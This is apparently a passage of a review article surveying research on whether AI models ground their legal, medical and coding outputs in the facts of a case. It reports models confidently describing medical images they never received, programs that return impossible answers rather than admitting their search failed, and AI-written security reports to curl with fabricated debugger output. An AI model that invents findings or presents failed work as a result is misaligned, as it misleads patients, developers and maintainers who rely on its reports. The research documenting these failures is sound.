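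A model that ignored the facts and predicted a violation every time would have been right in 17 of the 22 cases, as often as GPT-5.4 was with either of the longer prompts and one case fewer than its best result. Raina and colleagues conclude that the accuracy reflects the usual outcome, not legal analysis. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because only five cases ended without a violation, too few to show whether the model could recognize them. The expert's prompt, as printed, also mistakenly tells the model to predict a violation if the interference *was* necessary, rather than if it was not.

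Other results suggest that GPT-5.4 did use the facts. Every paragraph number it cited was real, and it cited 81–86% of the paragraphs it was given that the Court had relied on. It also cited more than it needed, about 21 paragraphs per case compared with the Court's 13. A generic assessment would be unlikely to cite most of the paragraphs the Court relied on, though citing a paragraph doesn't show that the model gave it the right weight.

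An assessment can discuss many facts of a case and still miss an important one. In one case, a prison in Türkiye had withheld 61 pages of internet printouts that a prisoner's wife had sent him. He said they concerned physiotherapy and a course in real-estate management. With no strategy in the prompt, GPT-5.4 discussed these purposes in detail and predicted a violation, mainly because the prison had never examined the contents of the pages. The Court found no violation, accepting that checking large volumes of printouts would overwhelm prison staff and that printouts carry risks that published books do not.

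The Turkish Constitutional Court had already applied similar reasoning to photocopies, and a paragraph of the facts explained that reasoning. GPT-5.4 cited 15 other paragraphs but not that one, so its assessment left out a fact that weighed against its conclusion. The Court also relied on government arguments that the model was not given, so the wrong prediction was not entirely due to the model.

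Raina and colleagues call the model's analyses "structurally complete but substantively shallow". This judgment is harsher than the students' ratings, which averaged about 4 out of 5, but it fits the model's recurring errors. The model drew vague conclusions where the Court was firm, relied too heavily on national courts' findings and did not weigh practical considerations well in the fourth step.

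Three LLM judges, including GPT-5.5, rated the same assessments. They ranked the prompts in the same order as the students did, but their scores for individual assessments correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues therefore warn against replacing human raters with LLM judges. However, most of the students' scores were close to the top of the scale, and the students agreed with each other on exact scores little more than chance would predict, so no judge could have tracked their average closely.

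### Appeals that turn on new evidence

A model writing an appeal judgment may have to account for new evidence, like the lawyer who finds the agent's email after writing the memo. For *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,351 pairs of Chinese judgments, each with a first ruling and the ruling on appeal. Chinese appeal courts can admit new evidence. The model receives the first judgment and any facts newly established on appeal, and has to write the appeal judgment.

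Appeal courts upheld the first ruling in 89% of these pairs, so a model could be right 89% of the time by upholding every ruling. Yang and colleagues removed this advantage by testing models on 500 upheld and 500 reversed rulings, where the same strategy scores 50%. Eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 35% and 67% when working alone, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring highest. Two models specialized in Chinese law scored 35% and 37%. Because these scores are below 50%, the models must have had other problems besides upholding too often, perhaps unclear or missing rulings.

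An LLM judge also scored each judgment's treatment of the facts from 0 to 5. A score of 2 or 3 meant the judgment recounted the first trial accurately but left out the new facts. The models' averages ranged from 1.98 to 2.54, which suggests that they often repeated the first trial's account without the new facts. But these averages could come from a mix of good and bad judgments, and the LLM judge's scores for facts correlated only moderately with those of legal experts (0.45 on a sample of 50 cases). Appeal courts also reverse rulings because of legal or procedural mistakes, so a wrong prediction does not always mean a model ignored new evidence.

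Yang and colleagues improved accuracy by dividing the work into stages, with separate copies of a model identifying the disputed issues, finding the relevant law, predicting the outcome and writing the judgment. Accuracy rose from 61% to 67% for the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in the test, and from 58% to 63% for a smaller one (averaged over three runs). The smaller model did worse when it used the same number of calls to revise its own work (54%) or to compare several attempts (46%), so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

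### Invented citations are a separate problem

Earlier research on generated legal analysis concentrated on faulty citations, which a generic memo need not contain. Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, studied a task in which a model writes the next paragraph of a US court document, given the text so far and passages from the cases it should cite. They used the neutral word "gap" for any difference between the model's paragraph and the original, and sorted gaps into three groups:

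- *Intrinsic gaps* are failures to follow the instructions or context, such as repetition, the wrong citation format or an informal style.
- *Target mismatches* are acceptable differences in how the paragraph arranges its cases and claims.
- *Citation content mismatches* include invented or missing citations and claims that the cited case does not support.

A law professor helped label 40 examples. The researchers used 20 of them to prompt a model to detect gaps and 20 to test it. They then ran a detector on 500 paragraphs from each of GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. The detector flagged about 80% of the paragraphs as containing an intrinsic gap or a citation content mismatch. These models are now old, and the detector tended to report too many gaps.

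The 80% also doesn't measure how often output is generic. The taxonomy has no category for a paragraph that states a rule correctly, cites a real case for it and never applies it. Such a paragraph could be rated acceptable, while one that applied the law well but formatted a citation wrongly would count as a hallucination. Both kinds of error occurred in the Polish exam, where Claude cited articles that do not exist and GPT-4.1 relied on excerpts from the board's rulings that had little to do with the case. A citation checker would catch the nonexistent articles but might well approve the rulings.

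### Better results on short questions

Models apply facts much more reliably when the question is short. Claude Fable 5 leads Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard (2025, updated October 2026) with 88.6%. The best models score about 92% on spotting issues and on deciding the outcome of a set of facts under a given rule. Many of these tasks can't be answered correctly without using the facts, so the scores are good evidence that current models can connect facts to rules.

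GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet each score about 83% on the same leaderboard, although the Polish committee gave them 37 and 30 out of 100. The law, the language and the marking all differ, so the gap does not isolate the effect of length. But a short question usually points to the relevant rule and contains few irrelevant facts, whereas the writer of a judgment has to pick out the fact that matters from many. A direct test would change that fact and ask for the judgment again, as the LexGuard tests do.

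## Evidence from medical work

In medicine, researchers can remove part of a case, such as an X-ray or a health record, and see whether the answer changes. These experiments show that models will write confident reports on images they never received and can answer many medical test questions without the image. The experiments also show that models do use images and records when they have them.

### Reports on missing images

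In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to licence plates. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, should have pointed out that there was no image, but over 60% of the time on average they confidently described visual details. The researchers call the imagined image a *mirage*.

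AI models can fill in the template of an image report without being given an image. GPT-5 answered one question with a chest X-ray report under the standard headings, "Findings" and "Impression", describing a heart of normal size and clear lungs. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on a nonexistent brain scan. Asked what tissue was on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with supporting detail. Unlike the generic lease memo, these answers contain invented facts.

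The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described missing images 90–100% of the time. Consumer chat apps flagged the missing image more often than the APIs the researchers used, but lost this advantage when the prompt mentioned an attachment. The rates also depend on how GPT-5 judged the responses. It counted every response as a mirage, even one that described nothing visual, unless the response admitted that the image was missing or showed any uncertainty.

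The invented findings tend to be diseases. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached, without attaching one, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. Diseases outnumbered normal results and refusals combined, and heart attack and melanoma were among the most common. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could therefore report cancer instead of asking for the picture again.

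### Test scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also measured how well models do on standard benchmarks without the images. They ran four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, and defined the *mirage score* as

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the images}}{\text{accuracy with the images}} \times 100\%$$

On average, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

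Lucky guesses account for part of this. Random guessing on a yes/no test is right half the time, so a model that scored 80% with the images would have a mirage score of about 63% by guessing alone. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes/no questions in this study. The prompts also named the benchmark, which raised accuracy in a separate check with Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests the model had learned something about these benchmarks in training.

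The researchers tested how well a model could do using only patterns in the questions. They trained a text-only version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading model tested and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

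Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test beforehand. It must have learned which answers tend to go with which questions. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't require reading an X-ray. The radiologists had no chance to study 100,000 practice questions, so the comparison does not show who is better at reading X-rays.

To find questions that give away their answers, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it was less accurate than when the prompt did not mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in 5.

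The researchers suggest that a model told to guess becomes cautious and relies on obvious clues, such as which answer is most common, whereas a model that proceeds as if it had an image also uses less obvious patterns in the questions. They acknowledge that this is an inference, because they did not examine the model's internal workings. The added sentence also asked GPT-5.1 to write out its reason, so knowing that the image was missing may not explain the whole drop. Either way, asking a model to guess will not identify every question it can answer without the image.

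### What a high score without the image proves

A high score without the images proves that the questions can be answered from their text, but not that a model ignores an image it has. Suppose a question describes an elderly smoker who is losing weight and coughing up blood, and asks what the X-ray shows. A model without the X-ray would probably answer "a tumour" and be right. A model that studied the X-ray would give the same answer, so nobody could tell the two apart by their scores. Even the first model's answer is not generic, because it depends on the patient's history and symptoms, which are facts of the case.

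The study's own figures show that images mattered. The table gives results for two of the medical benchmarks, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine). The last column shows accuracy on the questions left after a cleaning procedure called B-Clean.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
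| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy more than doubled on both benchmarks when it was given the images, so it cannot have ignored them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. This contradicts Asadi and colleagues' statement that accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them in every pairing of model and benchmark. They do say that they are not claiming that models never use images.

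B-Clean is a proposed method for comparing models more fairly. It runs every model without the images, removes each question that any of them answers correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. It removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA and 74% of those in MedXpertQA-MM, and changed the ranking of models on two of the three benchmarks it was applied to.

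The procedure also removes questions whose text doesn't give away the answer, because models can guess them correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%, of the questions. Every model got the remaining questions wrong without the image, so a model that repeated those answers would score zero. The low scores in the last column are therefore partly a result of the selection, and Asadi and colleagues warn against reading them as absolute measures. Still, the models did only about as well as guessing on the remaining MicroVQA questions, so the images evidently gave them little help there.

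### Degrading the image step by step

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tested more closely whether a model uses its images. They took questions that a model answered correctly and confidently with a clear image, then added noise or blur in steps until the image was completely black. A model answering from the question alone should not change its answers.

Of the three models screened, only Google's MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers to study. None of its correct answers on 256 retinal photographs and 346 photographs of skin lesions stayed correct through every step to the black image. On 128 yes/no radiology questions, 37 answers stayed correct through all the noise steps and 32 through all the blur steps. The right answer to most of these was "No", which was also MedGemma's usual reply to a black image. So roughly a quarter of its correct radiology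 answers didn't need the image, and the rest depended on it in some way.

That dependence may not mean that MedGemma had found the relevant detail. Noise can disturb a model without hiding the lesion, and Hao and Floresca note that their method does not establish whether visual evidence still influences the answers. They suggest replacing the image with a matched one as a further test.

MedGemma could also decline to answer. For each set of images, the researchers found the level of image degradation at which confident, correct answers were no more common than if the model had given the same answer every time. At that level, MedGemma still answered for every skin lesion and for 84–87% of the radiology questions. For the retinal photographs, it answered 65% of the time under noise but only 16% under blur. A model can thus depend on a clear image and still answer when the image is too poor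 to support reliable answers.

MedGemma's answers, and whether it answered at all, also depended partly on the order of the answer options, which has nothing to do with the patient. When the researchers reversed the order and showed the clear images again, only 40% of the skin answers, 67% of the radiology answers and 86% of the retinal answers were still confident and correct. MedGemma had declined to grade any of the black retinal images with the options in their original order, but it graded all of them after the reversal.

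### Removing the photograph or the health record

*IMCBench* (Xenochristou, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice models give in simulated dermatology consultations. One model played a patient with a skin complaint, and the model under test advised the patient. The tested model had a real photograph of a skin lesion and an invented health record that listed conditions, medicines, allergies and test results. Two LLM judges scored each conversation from 1 to 5. The safety score depended mainly on whether the tested model firmly referred the patient to a professional when the condition required it.

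The Amazon researchers tested four models on 150 scenarios each, with and without the photograph or the record. Removing the photograph lowered the average safety score by 0.18 points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.27), and removing the record lowered it by 0.23 (0.13 to 0.32). Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest drop without the photograph, at 0.29, and the reasoning version of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the largest drop without the record, at 0.38. For GPT-5.2, neither effect was clearly different from zero.

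This is causal evidence that the advice depended on both sources. The drops are small for a five-point scale, but the test probably understates the dependence, because the simulated patient still described the lesion in words when there was no photograph, and the model could still ask about the patient's history when there was no record. Removing the record did not change the separate accuracy score, but there was little reason to expect a change, since that score mostly measures how well a model describes the lesion.

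Generic advice can also score well on safety. The rubric does not penalize referring a patient with a harmless lesion, as long as the urgency is reasonable, so a model could tell every patient to see a dermatologist within two weeks and often score well. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest accuracy of the eight models in the main test (2.49) but scored 3.45 for safety, above GPT-5.2's 3.05. Xenochristou and colleagues suggest that models with limited visual understanding may score well on safety by referring patients more often.

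The main test also suggests that models can describe a case and then give advice that doesn't fit it. Safety scores were 0.27 points lower for malignant lesions than for benign ones, although the models described both about equally well. With malignant lesions, they often gave a reassuring explanation and told the patient to seek care only if the lesion did not improve, for example within 7 to 14 days.

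The judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were also among the models tested. Their safety scores were within one point of two clinicians' average in 89% of 35 conversations, but the researchers had tuned the rubric on those conversations. One point is also several times larger than the effects of removing the photograph or the record, although averaging over 600 conversations reduces random error.

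### Finding the fact that would change the answer

Someone who understands why a diagnosis fits a patient should be able to say which finding would point to a different diagnosis. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to do this for 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After a model answered a question, the researchers chose another option as the target. The model then had to find what was in effect a material fact, by making the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, and answer the changed question.

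One question asked for the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a man weighing 50 kg. The dose is 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL, or 1,500 units. To reach the target of 3,000 units, MedGemma correctly doubled the man's weight. Another question described a man with inflamed sections of bowel and asked which finding would be most specific to his condition. GPT-4o mini changed the man to a woman, which did not change the answer.

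A change counted as valid if the model's new answer was the target and the change was plausible and limited. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25%) met this standard. The researchers sorted the other 672 into four categories:

| Category | Share of invalid changes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 57.3% | The change was plausible, but the answer did not move to the target |
| Too dramatic | 26.0% | The model changed more of the case than it needed to |
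| Circular | 15.5% | The model asserted the target answer instead of changing a clinical fact |
| Format failure | 1.2% | The researchers' program could not read the output |

Models that answered the original questions about equally well differed greatly on this task. MedGemma answered 87% correctly and made valid changes in 63% of its attempts. A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs answered 82% correctly but made valid changes in only 10%. Exam accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can identify the facts an answer depends on.

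The study is weaker evidence that models ignore those facts when they answer. In a same-direction failure, the model may have changed an immaterial fact, as GPT-4o mini did, or it may have changed a material one and then failed to account for it. Some targets may also have been impossible to reach, because the researchers used the first option that differed from the model's answer. One option in the heparin question was 30 units, which would be right only for a patient weighing 1 kg. The models were also small or old, and automated judges, mostly GPT-4o mini, assessed plausibility without a check by clinicians.

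Purkayastha and colleagues also tested the opposite fault by adding a phrase about the patient's race and sex to each question and leaving the rest of the case unchanged. The answer changed in 20% of 5,400 comparisons. But the added phrase sometimes contradicted the case, as when a question about a 25-year-old woman began by describing a 45-year-old white man. The models' outputs were also partly random, so some answers might have changed without the added phrase.

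### When the model has to ask for the facts

The strongest evidence that models can use the facts of a medical case comes from a task in which they must first gather those facts. Microsoft published the results in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In its system, MAI-DxO, a language model acts as a panel of physicians who discuss what to ask and which tests to order. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

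Medical AI models usually look at all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Whoever writes a vignette has already chosen which findings to include, so a model doesn't have to work out what to look for. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that removes this help, which Microsoft first developed for an earlier version of its diagnostic tool.

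Each case starts with two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which have not improved with antibiotics. The system can ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file but reveals a finding only when the system specifically requests it. If the file lacks a test result, the Gatekeeper makes up one that is consistent with the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

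The system therefore has to judge which facts might matter before it has them, revise its hypotheses after each result and decide when it has enough information. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated total cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

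The diagnoses ranged from Covid-19 pneumonia to a rare tumour that caused low blood sugar in a newborn, so a model could not score well by giving the usual answer, as it could in the European Court cases. To score 83%, it had to reach conclusions that depended closely on the individual patient. Memorization is also an unlikely explanation, at least for the earlier version, because its accuracy was about the same on the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

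Most of this ability seems to come from the language model itself. In the earlier study, o3 alone scored 79%, and the panel raised this to between 82% and 86%, depending on the setup. The setup that scored 82% also cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735.

The comparison with physicians has limits. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would refer such cases to specialists. All the patients in the hard cases were ill, so those cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The accuracy score covers only the diagnosis, and a system that diagnoses correctly could still write generic treatment advice. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to the system and physicians will assess them independently.

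## Evidence from code

A computer can run a program and check its answers, so researchers can measure how often code looks finished but solves the wrong problem. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (May 2026), Wang, Song and colleagues had three models write programs for 100 problems, such as scheduling bus drivers, choosing sites for warehouses and filling in number puzzles. Their benchmark, CP-SynC-XL, has 4,577 *instances*, or sets of input data, such as a particular list of sites and costs. The results cover the 2,565 instances that a reference program could check within 256 seconds.

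A model writes one program for each problem, and the program has to handle every instance. The case is therefore the problem description, and its material facts are the rules the program must follow.

### Answers in the right format

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as *provided* if the program returned it within 256 seconds and in the required format. They counted it as *correct* if it also obeyed the problem's rules and, where the problem asked for the best solution, was as good as the reference program's. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, provided answers to 78.1% of the instances when it wrote plain Python, but correct answers to only 63.4%, so nearly one in five of the answers it provided was wrong.

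In plain Python, the model has to write both the rules and the procedure that searches for a solution. The researchers also had models write only the rules, in either Python or the specialist language MiniZinc, and leave the search to OR-Tools, Google's software for such problems.

| Method | GPT-5.3-Codex: provided | GPT-5.3-Codex: correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro: provided | Gemini 3.1 Pro: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
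| Plain Python | 78.1% | 63.4% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 78.6% | 70.2% | 81.6% | 71.6% |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 56.5% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 54.4% |

The gap between how many answers were provided and how many were correct shows how many wrong answers a format check alone would miss. A program can also fail because of an ordinary bug, so the gap does not show that a program ignores its problem.

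### Why the programs were wrong

To find the causes, Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong answers from the Python programs that used OR-Tools. All of them broke the problem's rules. OR-Tools solves whatever problem it receives, so the mistakes had to come from how the model translated the description into code.

| Cause | Share of the 750 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar template | 16% | The program requires a visit to every city, though the problem lets the traveller skip some |
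| Skipped constraints | 38% | The program includes most of the rules in a long description but leaves out one or two |
| Ambiguous output format | 36% | The program marks an unmatched patient in a way that the checker does not accept |
| Misread special values | 10% | The program reads a fuel cost of 0 as "no road" when it means "free" |

The first cause is recall of a familiar problem, which also explains many wrong answers to altered puzzles. In the Travelling Purchaser problem, a buyer needs certain products that different cities sell at different prices. The buyer wants to minimize the total cost of travel and purchases, and may skip cities. Its name and setting resemble those of the much better-known Travelling Salesman problem, in which the salesman has to visit every city.

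GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote programs that require the buyer to visit every city, even when one city sells everything the buyer needs. They used an OR-Tools command that requires a single loop through every city unless the program gives each city the option of being left out, and they did not include that option. If one city sells everything for $30 and the round trip costs $10, the best plan costs $40. If a tour of all the cities costs $25, a program that requires the full tour can't do better than $55.

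These programs read the actual cities and prices, so they aren't entirely generic, but they ignore the rule that makes this problem different from the familiar one. They would have been much closer to correct if the description had required a visit to every city.

The full tour does not explain all the failures on this problem, because a tour of every city should be valid but expensive, and these answers broke the rules. Wang and colleagues attribute half of the failures to missing constraints that should have linked the purchases to the route.

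A program that skips a constraint also fails to use a material fact, although the rest of it may fit the problem well. It is like a lease memo that addresses the 45 days' notice but overlooks the agent's email. Running the program doesn't reveal the omission, because OR-Tools finds a valid solution to the problem as coded, without the missing rule.

The other two causes involve different defects. In a problem about kidney exchanges, all three models marked a patient without a match by pointing the patient's entry back to itself. The checker rejected this convention, but the problem description did not specify one, so the models may have understood the problem completely. In a problem about a journey on limited fuel, GPT-5.3-Codex noticed the zeros in the data but misinterpreted them rather than ignoring them.

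By this reading, missing grounding accounts for between 16% and 54% of the audited failures, depending on whether skipped constraints count. The range is rough because the auditors mostly assigned one cause to each problem, and all the failures they attributed to a familiar template came from two of the 12 problems they examined. The study also gives inconsistent figures for DeepSeek-V3.2. Its main results imply about 215 wrong answers with this method, but the audit starts from 469.

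### Impossible answers when the search fails

Some of the plain-Python programs, which are not part of the 750, failed more strikingly. One puzzle gives a list of small squares and asks where to put them so that they fill a large square without overlapping. If there were more than 34 small squares, or the large one was more than 90 units wide, GPT-5.3-Codex's program put every small square in the same corner without searching for a solution. It also returned impossible placements when its search reached a fixed limit.

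The list has the right length and uses valid coordinates, so it counts as provided. But it depends only on the number of squares, so any two puzzles with 40 squares would get the same list, even if their dimensions differed. DeepSeek-V3.2 did something similar on a chess puzzle. When its program's search failed, the program listed the squares of the board in order, under a comment that read "hope for the best".

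These programs search for real solutions to the easier instances and ignore the facts only when they give up, though they could have reported that they had found nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no wrong answers to the square-packing puzzle, and the researchers describe it as unusually willing to return no answer. They estimate that faults in the search procedure, including these fallbacks, caused about 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in plain Python, compared with 29% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

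Asking for faster programs introduced another kind of template. One standard technique saves time by treating interchangeable options as the same. For example, if two bus drivers are identical, a program needs to consider only one of the two schedules produced by swapping them. But if only one driver has a licence for the night bus, the technique can rule out the correct schedule. Models rarely checked whether the options were interchangeable. When they used one version of the technique in MiniZinc, accuracy fell on 33–46% of the problems, depending on the model.

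Accuracy fell on these problems but rose on others. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the average change on problems with this kind of technique was slightly positive. Across all problems and methods, asking for speed changed the accuracy of the two stronger models by less than 4 percentage points.

### Generic comments in code review

Before a project accepts a change to its code, other developers usually review it. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 179 proposed changes to open-source Java and Python projects. For each file, they gave ChatGPT the original code and the change. They instructed it to list any issues or answer "none", to be brief and not to describe the change.

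ChatGPT made 1,290 comments, and 1,189 of them did not match anything a human reviewer had written. The researchers inspected 292 of these and felt able to judge 269:

| Judgement | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 43% |
| Not meaningful | 68 | 25% |
| Generic: asks if additional changes are needed | 44 | 16% |
| Generic: asks the developer to double-check the change | 34 | 13% |
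| Generic: summarizes the change | 8 | 3% |

In total, 86 comments (32%) were generic. The researchers added these categories after finding that many comments, though not wrong, gave the developer nothing to act on. This failure is similar but not identical to the one in the first lease memo. One of their examples describes a new warning about repeated delays and calls it sensible. That comment repeats facts about the change, so it could hardly appear in a review of another one, but it makes no use of those facts.

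Other comments really would fit most changes. Crupi and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT made some very general remarks in almost every review, such as a complaint that new code lacked detailed comments. In one case, this complaint counted as a partial match for a human reviewer's request to explain a piece of code better, although the human had also supplied the new wording. Such complaints may therefore have raised ChatGPT's score slightly, but it still fully or partly matched only 23% of the human comments, and fully matched 10%.

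The comments in the "not meaningful" category show other errors. ChatGPT warned that two log messages would duplicate each other, although one appeared only when a system grew and the other only when it shrank. It had used the right lines but misunderstood them. In another comment, it relied on an invented label that was not in the code.

ChatGPT also found a bug that the human reviewers had missed. A program was supposed to shorten two lists if they became too long, but it saved the shortened second list under the name of the first. Finding this mistake required reading the code closely. The 43% of comments that were meaningful are therefore evidence that even this model often used the facts.

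The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The researchers also looked at only one file at a time in the main test. To see whether missing context caused the poor results, they repeated the test on 155 of the changes with a description of the change, all the affected files and as many related files as would fit. The extra context did not improve the reviews overall. Generic comments fell to 21%, but meaningful ones also fell, to 31%. ChatGPT approved 56% of the changes without comment, compared with 4% before, although human reviewers had found a problem in every one.

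### Security reports to curl

curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet, runs on billions of devices. In 2019, the project began paying people who reported security flaws. In January 2024, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that 64 of the 415 reports so far had described real vulnerabilities. He had begun to receive AI-generated reports that were wrong but took longer to dismiss because they looked better than the usual bad ones.

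Some of these reports were made up. In May 2025, someone reported an attack on curl's code for HTTP/3, a newer version of the protocol that browsers use. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, the report looked credible and included output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But the debugger output was fake, and the function identified as the cause did not exist in curl. According to Stenberg's slides for the talk Brockmeier covered, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), the reported crash did not happen either.

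Other reports were generic. *Buffer overflow in strcpy*, by rootgh0st (2024), begins by describing "a classic case of a buffer overflow" in "the program". `strcpy` is a standard function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available. Text that is too long overwrites other data, which an attacker may be able to exploit. This applies to `strcpy` in any program. The opening description does not address whether curl could ever pass it text that was too long, which is the material fact in this case. Stenberg put the report on his public list of AI slop.

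A report from December 2023, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, falls between the two. It made a similar claim about a specific part of curl and proposed replacement code. Stenberg read the code three times and found no overflow. When he asked where it was, the answers contained more invented claims. The report included details from the case, but they did not support its conclusion.

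A maintainer can expose the HTTP/3 report just by searching for the function, but has to work out whether a generic report's warning applies to this code before rejecting it. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours.

People can write generic reports without AI. Stenberg's slides list human reports with titles such as "git repository found" and "arbitrary file read via file://". These findings might be serious on a company's private server, but curl's source code is public, and the program is supposed to read a local file when a user gives it an address that starts with `file://`.

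By July 2025, Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's reports as AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. In February 2026 he estimated that 30–70% were slop, but said the share was hard to assess. At the start of that month, the project stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne, its reporting platform. It returned in March and found that the reports had changed. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, even though almost every report now used AI.

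| Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Up to January 2024 | 64 of 415 (15%) |
| January to early July 2025 | about 5% |
| Stenberg's estimate in February 2026 | 1 in 20 to 1 in 30 |
| March and April 2026 | 15–16% |
| One scan by Anthropic, November 2026 | 5 of 45 (11%) |

Better AI tools are one explanation for the recovery, but ending the payments may also have driven away people who sent in reports without checking them. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg's early impression, in February, was that ending the payments might make little difference. In a poll that Stenberg describes as unscientific, maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. This suggests that the change did not depend only on curl's own decisions.

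The improvement lasted. In October 2026, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that he no longer called the reports slop, because they were typically accurate, though much too wordy. The problem was now that there were too many of them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announced that the project would handle all but the most serious reports in public so that more people could help.

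The confirmation rate understates how well these reports now fit the code. In November, Anthropic's automated scanning service sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. As Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real fault in curl, which a generic report could do only by luck. Three of the others did not describe bugs. The last had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

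The remaining problem is mainly one of judgement. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Whether a bug is a vulnerability often depends on facts outside the faulty lines, such as whether an attacker could trigger it in practice. His October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context. The maintainers had also raised their standard for minor vulnerabilities shortly before the scan, which lowered the confirmation rate.

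### Patches that maintainers would not merge

A patch can pass a project's tests and still not be good enough to merge, because tests check how a program behaves, while maintainers also care about how the code fits into the rest of the project. In the code-review study, 266 of the 447 human comments asked for changes that would not affect the program's behaviour. In one case, a developer had replaced a value of type "Time" with one of type "Duration", and the reviewer asked for the value's name to be changed to match. The program would pass the same tests with either name. ChatGPT matched only 8% of such comments.

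Such a patch may lack grounding if it ignores the project's names, conventions or existing functions. It may also have another defect, such as code that would be hard to read in any project. The comments in the study were about changes that maintainers eventually merged, so they show what tests miss but not how often maintainers reject AI-written code.

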